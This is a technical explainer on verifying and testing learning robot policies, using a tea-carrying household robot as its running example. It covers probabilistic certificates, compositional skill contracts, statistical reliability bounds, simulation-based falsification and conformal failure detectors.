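A guarantee relative to the old policy is worth little if the old policy was dangerous. A certificate instead proves that the new policy satisfies a specification, at least in a given model. To limit the probability of harm, researchers often use a supermartingale, a function V that gives every state a number such that:

- V is never negative
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state
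- V never rises in expectation from one step to the next under the policy

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most V(start). If V(start) is 0.02, the risk is at most 2%.

To see why, we can imagine freezing each possible run when it becomes unsafe. The average of V over all runs still never exceeds V(start). V is at least 1 on the frozen runs and at least 0 on the others, so the share of frozen runs can't exceed V(start).

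Suppose the robot crosses a doorway and then a rug, and has a 1% chance of spilling the tea at each. Let V be 0.02 at the doorway, 0.01 at the rug, 0 after delivery and 1 after a spill. At the doorway, the expected next value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199, which is below 0.02. At the rug, it is 0.01, which equals V there. So the condition holds, and the risk for the trip is at most 2%. Checking this takes one step of calculation per state, however long the errand is.

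For a neural policy, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) describes a loop that learns one:

1. A learner proposes a policy and a function V, both neural networks.
2. A verifier checks the required properties over the whole state space.
3. If a property fails, the verifier returns states where it fails, called counterexamples.
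4. The learner retrains both networks with the counterexamples, and the loop starts again.

In this version, V must also fall by some minimum amount at each step until the robot reaches its goal. That rules out a policy that avoids spills by staying in the kitchen. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar loop to work out a bound on the probability.

The verifier can't test infinitely many states, so it divides the state space into cells. It tests one point in each and leaves a margin for how much the result could change within the cell. If a cell fails only because of the margin, the verifier splits it into smaller ones. The steeper V is, the smaller the cells have to be, so certifying very high safety levels takes a lot of computation. A 99.9999% chance of success, for example, requires V to rise from 1 at the start to a million in unsafe states (dividing by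 a million gives the form above). *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains the network to represent the logarithm of V instead, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

They tested this on one server, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons in each network. Success meant reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state:

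| System | State variables | Highest certified chance of success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| four simple control tasks | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 to 175 seconds on average |
| triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | about 8 minutes |
| planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | about 7 minutes |
| preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 minutes, and only in 5 of 10 attempts |

This method could probably handle the robot that brakes for a chair, which has only two state variables, but an arm with six joints has at least twelve. The method also requires the equations of motion and the distribution of the random disturbances. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) applies the same kind of loop to parts of a task, which keeps each proof smaller but requires a way to join the proofs.

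A certificate covers one policy, so π₄ needs a new check. Only the condition on how V changes from step to step involves the policy, so the developers can first test whether the old V still works. In experiments by Badings and colleagues, one pass of the verifier took around 20 seconds, and a typical task needed three to ten passes. They also began with policies from four other learning algorithms and could certify most of them on the two-variable tasks. Policies trained for longer tended to take slightly longer to verify.

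If the loop runs out of time, the developers don't know whether the policy is unsafe or the learner failed to find a V. If it succeeds, the certified policy may differ slightly from the one they submitted, because the learner adjusts the policy too, so they still have to test whether it does its job well.

### Projecting a network onto something simpler

Another way to check an update is to translate the network into a controller that is easy to verify. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) did this with a system called Revel, because repeatedly verifying a neural network during training took too much computation.

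Revel combines a neural network with a simple controller made of linear rules, each covering one region of the state space. A program has proved the simple controller safe in a worst-case model of the environment. This controller serves as the network's fallback, as in a Simplex architecture, and does not change while training improves the network. In the projection step that follows, Revel searches for a new set of linear rules that it can prove safe and that imitates the combined policy as closely as possible. Training then continues with the new rules.

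Unlike a fixed fallback, Revel's simple controller improves as the robot learns. But the projection loses whatever linear rules can't express, and someone has to supply the worst-case model in advance. SPICE, a 2023 follow-up by three of the same researchers, learns the model from data instead, but it goes back to checking individual actions, looking a few steps ahead before each one, rather than the whole policy.

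### Verifying the world model as it grows

Other researchers simplify the environment instead of the policy. They learn a compact model that a model checker can analyse and estimate how far it departs from the real environment. Delgrange proposes to build on this with "foundation world models", lasting models made of reusable parts, each with a measure of its own reliability. The agent would verify its world model continually while learning it. The 2026 paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiments. Some of its parts already exist:

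| Part | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards derived from a specification | translations from temporal logic, including restricted logics that agents can learn efficiently | using these rewards together with a learned, verifiable world model |
| Verification during learning | shields, certificates and safe policy improvement, with strong assumptions or on small systems | a verifier that tracks how safely the specification holds and rejects updates when the margin gets too small |
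| A measure of the model's reliability | error estimates, often overcautious and tied to a fixed set of data | estimates that change with the policy and mark unfamiliar places as uncertified |
| New models for new situations | language models that write programs, and model checkers that analyse them | a loop in which a language model writes a world model and revises it after each counterexample |

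For example, a delivery agent might find a corridor blocked. A language model would adjust the specification and write a small program describing the new situation. A model checker would look for contradictions between the specification and the program, and the agent would then try a plan and collect more data.

As with any model, an unsafe plan may pass if the program leaves out the forklifts. Letting the language model revise the specification is also dangerous, since a weaker rule against collisions would allow more plans to pass. People would probably have to set the safety rules separately and let the agent change only the rest of the specification. Delgrange acknowledges that generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow, and that errors may grow as specifications and models drift.

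### Changes outside the network

An agent's behaviour can change even if its network doesn't. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model agents that alter themselves through experience. Besides its network's parameters, such an agent may update its memory, tools, skills, prompts or workflow rules.

Suppose someone lying on the sofa asks the robot to leave the tea on the floor beside them, and the robot saves this as a preference. The request was harmless that evening, but following the saved preference would be dangerous when a toddler is visiting. Chen and colleagues argue that many failures occur this way, when an agent reuses legitimate information outside the conditions that made it safe. Screening new memories for harmful content wouldn't catch this preference, so the agent also needs a rule for when a stored memory may influence an action.

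The checks above cover few of these changes:

| What changes | Does a check on the new policy cover it? |
|---|---|
| Network parameters | Yes, within the limits on data and size described above |
| Memory | Only if the model treats the memory as part of the state, which makes the state space far larger |
| Prompts and workflow rules | Only if developers treat each edit as a new policy and repeat the check |
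| Tools and skills | Not if they add actions that are missing from the model or the data |

Certificates like those Badings and colleagues learn assume that the policy's action depends only on the current state, so a memory outside that state breaks the assumption. Safe policy improvement has no data on a new tool, and both SPIBB and *Deep SPI* avoid the risk by not using the tool. SPIBB would keep to the old policy, which never used it, and the limit in *Deep SPI* excludes actions that the old policy gave zero probability.

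A monitor that measures a robot's speed works whichever part of the agent has changed. A gate on tool calls also keeps working if every call passes through it and its rules cover any new tools. For agents that change in several ways at once, such outer checks are easier to maintain than a proof about the whole agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) adds that long-running agents that accumulate state are hard to upgrade or audit while they operate.

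A bad update is also harder to undo when it is stored outside the network. Developers can reload old parameters from a file, but deleting the preference about the floor may not be enough, because the robot may already have built it into a skill for serving tea. In a review that drew on 683 papers, Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair such copies, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. To check whether it lasts, developers would have to retest the agent after it has learned more.

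## When do verified skills add up to verified behaviour?

A robot needs several skills to serve tea. A skill is a policy for a limited task, such as picking up a cup, with stated conditions for starting and finishing. Engineers can check one skill much more easily than a whole errand, and when the robot updates a skill, they would like to recheck only that skill.

Suppose an errand consists of ten skills in a row, and each succeeds with probability 0.95 given that the ones before it succeeded. The probability that all ten succeed is

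0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole errand to succeed with probability 0.95, each skill must succeed with probability of about 0.995, which means failing at most once in 200 attempts instead of once in 20.

The multiplication is valid even when failures are dependent, provided that each skill's success rate is measured from the states in which the preceding skills leave the robot. Suppose a skill for carrying a cup works 99% of the time if the gripper holds the cup around the middle, and 55% of the time if it holds the cup near the rim. Testers who start one run in ten with a rim grip will measure a success rate of about 95%. If the pick-up skill always leaves the gripper near the rim, the carrying skill will succeed only 55% of the time in the full task, even though both skills passed their tests.

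### Funnels and contracts

For verified skills to add up to verified behaviour, every state in which one skill may end has to be a state from which engineers have verified the next. Robert Burridge, Alfred Rizzi and Daniel Koditschek applied this rule in 1999 to a robot that batted a thrown ball with a flat paddle until the ball came to rest at a chosen spot. An obstacle prevented the robot from simply carrying the ball there. Each of the robot's controllers worked like a funnel, taking the ball from a wide range of positions and speeds to a narrow one. They arranged the funnels so that each emptied into the mouth of another and the last ended at the goal. If something knocked the ball off course, the robot could switch to a controller whose funnel covered the ball's new state.

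Assume-guarantee contracts, which come from hardware and software verification, apply the same idea more broadly. A contract states what a component may assume and what it guarantees in return. The carrying skill might assume that the gripper holds the cup around the middle and that the floor stays dry. It might then guarantee, with probability 0.995, that the robot reaches the living room within 60 seconds without a spill. Two skills can be chained if the first skill's guarantee implies what the second assumes about its starting state. If a new version of the pick-up skill still meets its old contract, the check on the carrying skill remains valid.

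### Dividing a target among skills

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) applied this kind of reasoning to learned skills. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended it to agents that can't observe the full state. In their main example, an agent has to cross a labyrinth with a success probability of at least 0.95. Some rooms contain lava, and touching it ends the attempt.

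The agent has 12 skills for different parts of the labyrinth. Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a policy. For any two skills, either all exit states of the first are entry states of the second, or none are. After finishing a skill, the agent therefore has the same choice of next skills whichever exit state it ends in.

A high-level model describes the labyrinth as an MDP that omits what happens within a skill. Its states are groups of real states from which the same skills can start, and its actions are the skills. Skill c leads to its exit with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The model is a parametric MDP, meaning that the values p_c are not fixed at first.

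The main theorem assumes that each skill reaches its exit in time with a probability of at least p_c from every one of its entry states. Then, for any plan,

P(goal in the real environment) ≥ P(goal in the high-level model)

The proof takes the plan one skill at a time. A skill's chance of success is an average over its entry states, weighted by how often the agent starts from each. The chance is at least p_c from every entry state, so the average is also at least p_c. The bound therefore holds however often the previous skill ends in each entry state. For the carrying skill, p_c would be 0.55 if the entry states included rim grips, and a high-level model would show the problem immediately.

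Before training, nobody knows what the skills can achieve, so the method starts from the overall target. An optimisation program looks for the values p_c with the smallest sum for which some plan reaches the goal with probability 0.95, and these become the skills' individual targets. The system then trains the skill furthest below its target, tests it in 300 runs, and repeats the calculation with the result. Once a skill has used up its training budget, its target can't be set higher than what it has achieved. If no plan can meet the overall target any more, the method reports this, and the designers have to lower the overall target, allow more training or divide the task differently.

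In the first experiment, the agent moved on a grid with 1,600 states, and each action had a 10% chance of going wrong. The program began with the shortest route, which needed four skills and passed the lava. It set a target success probability of 0.97 for the skill for the upper lava room, but that skill reached only 0.88 in the 500,000 steps allowed. Even if the other three skills never failed, the route would have succeeded with a probability of at most 0.88. The program therefore switched to a longer route that avoided the lava. This route needed five skills with a target of 0.99 each, which together give a success probability of 0.95, and the agent learned all five.

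When the agent had only a camera image of its immediate surroundings, the lava skill reached 0.94 and the predicted total was 0.91, so the program changed the route again. In another version, the agent rolled a ball through a labyrinth in a physics simulator. With separate skills, it met the target after 450,000 training steps, while a single policy for the whole labyrinth had not met it after 13 million. On the grid, the separate skills needed fewer than 2 million steps and a single policy needed about 30 million. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair because the single policy had no information about the entry and exit conditions.

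They also built four ball labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the system already had every skill it needed, and before taking a step in that labyrinth, it calculated that it would meet the target. A robot in an open-ended environment needs to judge new tasks this way, from skills it already has, but the fourth labyrinth contained no new kinds of rooms.

The proved theorem relies on measured success rates. It requires each skill's success rate from the worst entry state, but the 300 test runs started from randomly drawn entry states, so they estimate average success. The carrying skill with the weak rim grip would score about 0.95 in such a test. Neary and colleagues call their estimates rough, particularly for the ball, which has infinitely many entry states. On the grid, the predictions still closely matched the whole system's measured success.

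The method also assumes that the agent can tell when a skill has finished. If the robot's camera reports a firm grip while the cup is slipping, the next skill starts outside its entry states and the bound no longer applies.

Finally, the high-level model treats all failures alike, so running out of time in a corridor counts the same as touching lava. If the probability of success is 0.95, we know only that the probability of harm is at most 0.05. Engineers can get a more useful limit by bounding the probability of harm separately for each skill. If each of ten skills spills the tea with a probability of at most 0.001 from any of its entry states, the errand spills it with a probability of at most 0.01.

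### Taking the way in into account

A worst-case figure can be too pessimistic when the worst entry state is rare. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) uses more information about each hand-over. It divides a building into rooms, trains one policy for each exit of each room, and computes a planner that chooses the exits. A policy's success depends on which door the agent came in through. For example, a household robot might cross the hallway safely if it enters from the kitchen, but pass the dog's basket if it enters from the bedroom and heads for the same exit. The paper proves that the best planner needs to store only which room the agent was in before.

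The policies are neural networks too large for the planner to analyse, so the method learns a simplified model of each room together with the policy. A theorem limits how much the policy's success can differ between the simplified model and the real room:

difference ≤ L × average episode length / (1 − γ)

L is the average error of the simplified model's predictions, and γ again makes later successes count for less. Developers can estimate L from simulated runs, so in practice the bound holds with a chosen level of confidence. Like the bound in *Deep SPI*, it can be very loose. With episodes of 200 steps on average, γ = 0.99 and L = 0.001, the bound is 20, although the quantity it limits lies between 0 and 1. In tests on a grid with moving obstacles, however, the observed success was close to the prediction. A standard algorithm trained on the whole grid never learned to reach the target.

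The planner's model assumes that the likelihood of each entry state depends only on the door. For a robot with a cup, it also depends on the skill that brought the robot there, so updating one skill could make the figure for the next skill wrong. A worst-case contract doesn't have this weakness.

### Proving each skill's share

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* proves a lower bound on each skill's probability of success instead of measuring it. Each skill's certificate holds from every starting state, given a known model of the motion and noise. Each skill ends in the region where the next begins, so multiplying the bounds gives a lower bound for the whole sequence.

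In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. The learner could not certify one policy to cover the whole trip. When the trip was divided into stretches between rooms, it certified enough skills for a route made up of three skills.

However, the proved bounds were low. The bound was 72.3% for the skill from the first room to the one above it, and 72.2% for the skill from there to the middle room. Together they guarantee only a 52% chance of success. The plotted runs of the three chosen policies never hit a wall, so the true probabilities may be much higher than the bounds.

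Dividing a task into several skills can weaken the guarantee. The agent could travel from the first room to the bottom right corner using one skill with a bound of 57.7%. It could also make the trip using two skills with bounds of 75.1% and 71.4%, which multiply to 53.6%. Shorter skills are usually easier to certify, but each additional skill multiplies the overall bound by another number below 1.

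Long chains of skills need a bound very close to 1 for each skill, and the paper derives a tighter bound from the same kind of certificate. It relies on a limit to how much the certificate's value can rise in one step, which means the agent needs a minimum number of steps to reach an unsafe state. With the values from the experiment, the tighter bound raises the guarantee from 99% to 99.87% per skill, and from 90% to 98.7% for ten skills in a row.

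### Combining skills by logic

Running skills one after another can fail to complete a task even when each skill works. A robot may have skills for reaching the kitchen and the living room, but it can't use them to visit both rooms without crossing a wet rug if their usual routes cross the rug.

*Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) trains basic skills that an agent can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Each skill estimates the value of every action for every goal and keeps track of constraints broken on the way. The agent takes the larger of two estimates for "or" and the smaller for "and", and uses subtraction for "not". To get events in the right order, the agent translates a temporal logic rule into an automaton and assigns a combined skill to each state.

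A policy built from basic skills provably completes the task and respects its constraints if the skills are optimal, actions have no random effects, and the agent can achieve every step of the task from any state. A household robot can't meet the last condition because it can't undo some changes, such as spilled tea.

In a simulated office, 11 basic skills let an agent carry out four tasks almost optimally without further training. One task was to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations. In a video game where neural networks learned the skills from images, the agent also did nearly as well as possible on average. But on the harder tasks, small weaknesses in the skills sometimes compounded into failures. The theorem doesn't cover these failures because it assumes optimal skills.

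Li, Ma and Belta (2017), in *Automata-Guided Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Skill Composition*, merge the automata of two tasks into one that records progress on both. Their method adds the value estimates for the two tasks, subtracts the overlap, and refines the result with stored experience. They tested it in a simulated kitchen, where each task was to find an object and put it away. The combined policy did considerably better than one trained on both tasks from the start.

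These are measured success rates, not guarantees. The paper argues that the automaton can also enforce safety rules, but it only determines which step comes next, not what the learned policy does on the way there. The specification language also omits the "always" operator, which many safety rules need.

Behaviour trees are a more practical format that robotics adopted from video games. A program works through a tree of conditions and skills many times a second, and each skill reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails. A fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds. If a robot loses its grip on an empty cup, the condition "cup in gripper" becomes false and the program runs the pick-up skill again.

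Michele Colledanchise and Petter Ögren showed in 2017 that behaviour trees generalise the funnel method, and proved conditions under which a tree reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. The conditions again concern the regions in which skills start and end. The tree provides no evidence about these regions, so someone still has to establish them for learned skills.

### Rewriting skills after a failed check

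Language models can write new skills much faster than people can check them. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, use a model checker both to test such skills and to improve them. A skill in their system has four parts:

- fixed safety rules, such as "if the robot observes a person, it stops at the next step"
- a rule for the skill itself
- program code that translates between the robot's commands and the terms in the rules
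- a template that a second language model uses to write plans

The process has three steps:

1. The model checker tests whether the skill's own rule is compatible with the fixed rules. If not, the first language model has to revise it.
2. The second model writes a plan. A program converts the plan into an automaton, and the model checker searches it for violations.
3. If the checker finds one, the first model receives a message naming the broken rule and rewrites the code and the template. The process then returns to step 2.

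Neither language model is retrained, so the improvement is stored in the skill, where people can read it. In one example, a drone had to stay below 10 metres, but its plan was to climb at 1 metre per second for ten seconds. The checker found that this would break the limit, and the revised skill halved the climbing speed. In another, a wheeled robot stopped when it detected a person and never moved again, which broke a rule about making progress.

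The tests used 11 rules and 400 plans for two robots, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a quadcopter. Some plans ran on the real robots, but the researchers measured task completion in simulation. The revised skills scored 97.2% for safety, compared with 93.5% for a method that retrained the language model. A method that improved an ordinary prompt levelled off at about 85%. On new requests similar to the old ones, the revised skills scored between 92% and 100%.

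The safety score is the average share of rules that a plan satisfies, not the share of plans that satisfy every rule. If each plan had to satisfy five rules and every faulty plan broke only one, a score of 97.2% would mean that 14% of plans were faulty. So the robot would still have to check each plan and reject any that break a rule.

A bigger problem is that a language model also writes the code that gives the rules their meaning, and nobody verifies that code. Yang and colleagues describe a case where the code calculated a drone's speed from its horizontal motion alone. It computed a speed of exactly 1 m/s for a plan whose true speed was 1.12 m/s, and the checker accepted the plan. Such errors seem uncommon, since replacing the generated code with handwritten code changed the final score by less than one percentage point. But that score is an average, so it can hide one very dangerous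 error.

The test in step 1 is also weak as the paper defines it, because it checks only whether at least one possible run satisfies all the rules. Two rules that conflict only when a person appears can pass, since they don't conflict in a run where nobody appears. The check in step 2 is more likely to catch such a conflict.

### Why verified parts can fail together

In the labyrinth theorem, an entry state is a complete description of the environment, but real interfaces contain only a few variables. Position and speed were enough for the rolling ball because nothing else could vary, whereas almost everything in a kitchen can vary.

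One danger is a side effect that isn't in the skill's contract. The pick-up skill may drip tea on the floor and still meet its exit condition, "cup in gripper, robot at the counter". This is also the entry condition of the carrying skill, which engineers verified on a dry floor. They can add "floor dry" to the contract and check it at the hand-over, but only if they think of it. A stricter contract lists everything a skill may change and forbids changes to anything else. In principle, this covers unforeseen side effects, but engineers then have to verify that the skill changes nothing else.

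The next skill may also start from a state that its contract allows but its training didn't include. Developers can reduce this risk by recording the states where the previous skill ends and training the next one from those states. If a state still looks unfamiliar, the robot could use a corrective skill, such as putting the cup down and gripping it again. In Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek's terms, this adds a funnel that leads back to familiar states.

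Skills that share a resource can each stay within their own limits and together exceed the total limit. If three skills run in sequence are each allowed two minutes and the tea has to arrive within five, all three can meet their contracts and the tea can still be late. The same can happen with battery charge. A fairly simple solution is for the planner to add up the worst-case amounts or include the remaining time and charge in the state.

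Skills that run at the same time are harder to combine. If the robot is moving at 0.6 m/s and the dog lies down 0.3 metres ahead, the robot has to brake at 0.6 m/s² or more to stop in time. Its collision avoidance skill can do this, but another skill can keep the tea in the cup only if the robot never brakes harder than 0.4 m/s². Each skill has a safe action, but no action is safe for both. With the gentler braking, the robot needs 0.45 metres to stop, so it should have slowed down earlier. Engineers therefore have to compute a safe set for the two skills together, which can be smaller than the overlap of their separate safe sets. The guarantees in *VASO* apply only to skills that run one at a time.

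An interrupted skill can leave necessary steps undone. If the doorbell rings while the robot is fetching milk, it may go to the door and leave the fridge open. The milk skill guarantees a closed fridge only if it runs to the end. To prevent this, developers can specify the points at which a skill may stop and supply a clean-up skill for interruptions at any other point.

Obligations can also get lost in an ordinary hand-over between skills. For example, a rule may require the robot to stop one step after it observes a person. If a person appears during the last step of one skill, a check of that skill alone finds no violation, because the skill has no next step. The next skill may then break the rule by starting to drive forward. A monitor for the whole errand catches this if it keeps its state when the robot switches skills.

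### When to check the whole errand again

With 12 skills, there are almost 250,000 possible sequences of five, far too many to test one by one. With contracts, only the 12 skills and their 144 ordered pairs need checking. This makes it feasible to approve a new task that uses old skills, but comparing contracts reveals only the problems they cover.

Running complete errands can expose the others, and it also tests the contracts themselves. If the contracts imply a success probability of at least 0.95 but the robot completes only 160 of 200 errands, bad luck is not a credible explanation. At least one contract must be wrong or incomplete, though the result doesn't show which.

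If an update to one skill stays within its contract, it makes sense to recheck that skill and run a sample of the errands that use it. The case for verifying the whole system again is much stronger when an update changes a contract, when two skills run together for the first time, or when the robot starts working somewhere with conditions the contracts don't cover.

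## How much can testing and statistics establish?

Suppose the robot carries 300 full cups to the living room and spills none of them. If each trip has the same probability p of a spill and the trips are independent, the chance of no spills is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is about 5% if p is 1%, and less if p is higher. Engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 1%.

After n clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p that solves

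(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing a rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If each trip counts as a trial, one robot making 20 trips a day would need more than 400 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such robots would need about five months.

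If k of the n trials failed, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its upper end p_U is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end p_L is the rate at which k or more failures would have that probability:

Σ (i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p_Uⁱ · (1 − p_U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) · p_Lⁱ · (1 − p_L)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. Three spills in 300 trips give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. If only the upper limit matters, engineers can put the whole 5% on that side, as the 3/n rule does. They then need this many trips to show a spill rate of at most 1%:

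| Spills | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

These numbers assume that the tests resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to be as likely in the test as it will be in operation. The numbers also assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the robot spills on 20% of trips in one home out of 20, because of the flooring, and never spills in the others. Its overall rate is 1%. Engineers who run all 300 trips in one randomly chosen home have a 95% chance of a clean record, but the formula gives 5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Their method includes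 the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

### Restarting the count

The limit of 3/n applies to one fixed policy. If the fleet of 1,000 robots receives a new policy every week, each version makes only 140,000 trips, and even if none of them failed, we could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 47,000. If the robots learn faster and their policy changes more often, each version makes fewer trips and we can establish less about it.

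Restarting the test from zero after each retraining can still be too lenient. Suppose every version spills on slightly more than 1% of trips, which is too many. Each version has almost a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trips, so if the developers retrain after every failed test, they have about an even chance of approving one within 14 attempts.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls a more cautious rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. The assessor counts the failure and the earlier successes, and assumes that the fix changed nothing. By the table above, after a spill on trip 50 the assessor would need 423 more clean trips, compared with 299 if the count restarted. After a spill on trip 250, however, the assessor would need only 223 more, so restarting would be stricter.Versions are also pooled on the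 assumption that the new one is no worse than the old one. That may be reasonable for a small correction to ordinary software, but a retrained network can get worse.

Some evidence still holds after an update. The braking distance of the fallback controller stays the same, and so does the success rate of a skill if neither its policy nor the states it starts from have changed. Scenes in which earlier policies failed are still useful tests for the new one, but passing them doesn't count towards n because they aren't a random sample of trips.

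### Searching for failures in a simulator

Simulated trips are cheap and can't scald anyone, and engineers don't have to choose them at random. In falsification, a program searches for a scene in which the system violates its specification. VerifAI is an open-source toolkit for this, and engineers often use it with Scenic, a language for describing scenes. For the tea robot, a search could go like this:

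1. An engineer writes a Scenic program for a family of scenes. The robot starts at the kitchen door with a cup that is 80% to 100% full, and the dog lies somewhere within two metres of the sofa and gets up at a random moment.
2. VerifAI picks specific values, and a simulator runs the scene.
3. A monitor computes the margin by which the specification held, such as the robot's smallest distance from the dog minus 20 centimetres.
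4. A search algorithm uses the margins so far to pick the next values, and favours scenes like those with small margins. A negative margin is a failure.

The engineers can then look for what the failures have in common. According to *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, VerifAI can help diagnose errors and can generate a runtime monitor for the conditions in which the system is safe. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) lists earlier projects in which researchers used VerifAI to choose tests for a real track, to evaluate a complete self-driving system, and to find faults in an aircraft's taxiing system and retrain it.

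A failure found this way is hard evidence that the robot can fail, at least in simulation. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence that the robot is safe, because it may have missed scenes in which the robot would fail. Engineers also can't take a failure rate directly from the results. If 30 of 100 simulated scenes ended in a collision, that is partly because the algorithm was designed to find collisions.

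### Rare events

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a "curse of rarity". Serious failures are so rare in a reasonably safe system that almost all the data provide little information about them, which makes safety hard to measure and improve. The paper cites an aircraft threshold of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate directly would take three billion flight hours without a failure.

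Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. Suppose a dog runs in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000 and the robot hits it in a tenth of those cases, a rate of one collision per 100,000 trips. Ordinary simulation would need ten million runs to produce about 100 collisions. If the engineers have the dog run out in half of all runs, 2,000 runs are enough. Each collision then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is

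100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001

which is the right answer with a 5,000th of the work. The weight contains the figure of one trip in 10,000, though. If real dogs run out ten times as often, the real collision rate is ten times the estimate. And a danger that nobody put in the simulator never gets any weight.

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate how often crashes will happen from data on near misses. For cars, the measure can be the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, which falls below zero in a crash. Statisticians fit a curve to the smallest recorded times and extend it to zero to estimate the chance of a crash. He et al. warn that the theory's assumptions often fail in practice, and that errors in fitting the curve make the estimates even less reliable.

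Their condition for approving a system shows what a simulator's errors do to the result. For the part of the risk that engineers estimate by sampling, the following sum has to be below the acceptable failure rate:

simulated failure rate + Δf + ΔE + ΔP

- Δf is the error from simulated robots behaving differently from real ones.
- ΔE is the sampling error from running a limited number of scenes.
- ΔP is the error from simulating scenes with the wrong frequencies.

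More simulation reduces only ΔE. After ten million clean runs, ΔE is about 3 in ten million. If the simulator treats wet floors as dry and so misses a spill on one trip in 1,000, Δf is 0.001, more than 3,000 times as large. To show by random comparison that the simulator wrongly passes at most one trip in a million, engineers would need about three million real trips, which simulation was meant to avoid. They can do better by comparing more than the final verdicts, such as how far real and simulated robots slide when braking, but then they have to argue that these measurements cover everything that matters.

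In a roadmap paper without experiments, He and colleagues propose proving safety formally for as many scenes as possible and using statistics only for the rest. The remaining scenes would tend to be the hardest to simulate.

### Setting an alarm by past runs

A failure detector is meant to detect when a robot's current run is going wrong, which testing before use can't do. At each moment, it computes a score that should rise when the robot is about to fail. Conformal prediction uses past runs to set how high the score must be to trigger an alarm.

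*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version. Engineers collect n successful runs that the detector wasn't trained on and note the highest score in each. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, which is the fifth largest.

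A new successful run then sets off a false alarm with a probability of at most α. If the new run is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when combined with theirs. It exceeds the threshold only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a probability of 5%. The argument works for any score, even a useless one, and requires no failed runs.

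But the guarantee limits only false alarms. A detector that outputs random scores satisfies it and misses about 95% of failures. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. To be 95% confident that their own set gives a rate of at most 5%, they would need to set the alarm threshold at the second-largest of the 99 scores.

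Scores often vary during a task, for instance because gripping a cup is harder than driving down a hallway. Many detectors therefore use functional conformal prediction, in which the threshold changes over time. Some calibration runs determine the typical score at each moment, and the others determine how far above it the threshold has to be.

### When the next run is different

The proof requires the old runs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent runs of one policy in the same conditions are exchangeable. Runs from before and after a policy update generally aren't, since the new policy may produce higher scores even when it succeeds. The same is true of runs from before and after a change in the home, such as a new rug. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists other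 changes that can break exchangeability, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot.

Acting on a calibration can make it less reliable. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each agent leaves a safety margin based on past prediction errors. Changing the margins changes how the agents move, so the old errors may no longer be representative. The paper corrects for this by considering how the error score would change under the new margins if all chance events stayed the same.

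Other robust variants raise the threshold enough to cover any shift up to a chosen size. The monitor in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) enlarges its error bounds in this way, then overrides the controller if the worst predicted path within them would break a rule. One simple measure of a shift is the largest change it can make to the probability of any event. If that change is at most 3 percentage points, engineers who want at most 5% false alarms can calibrate for 2%. If it could be 5 points or more, they can guarantee that limit only by never sounding the alarm.

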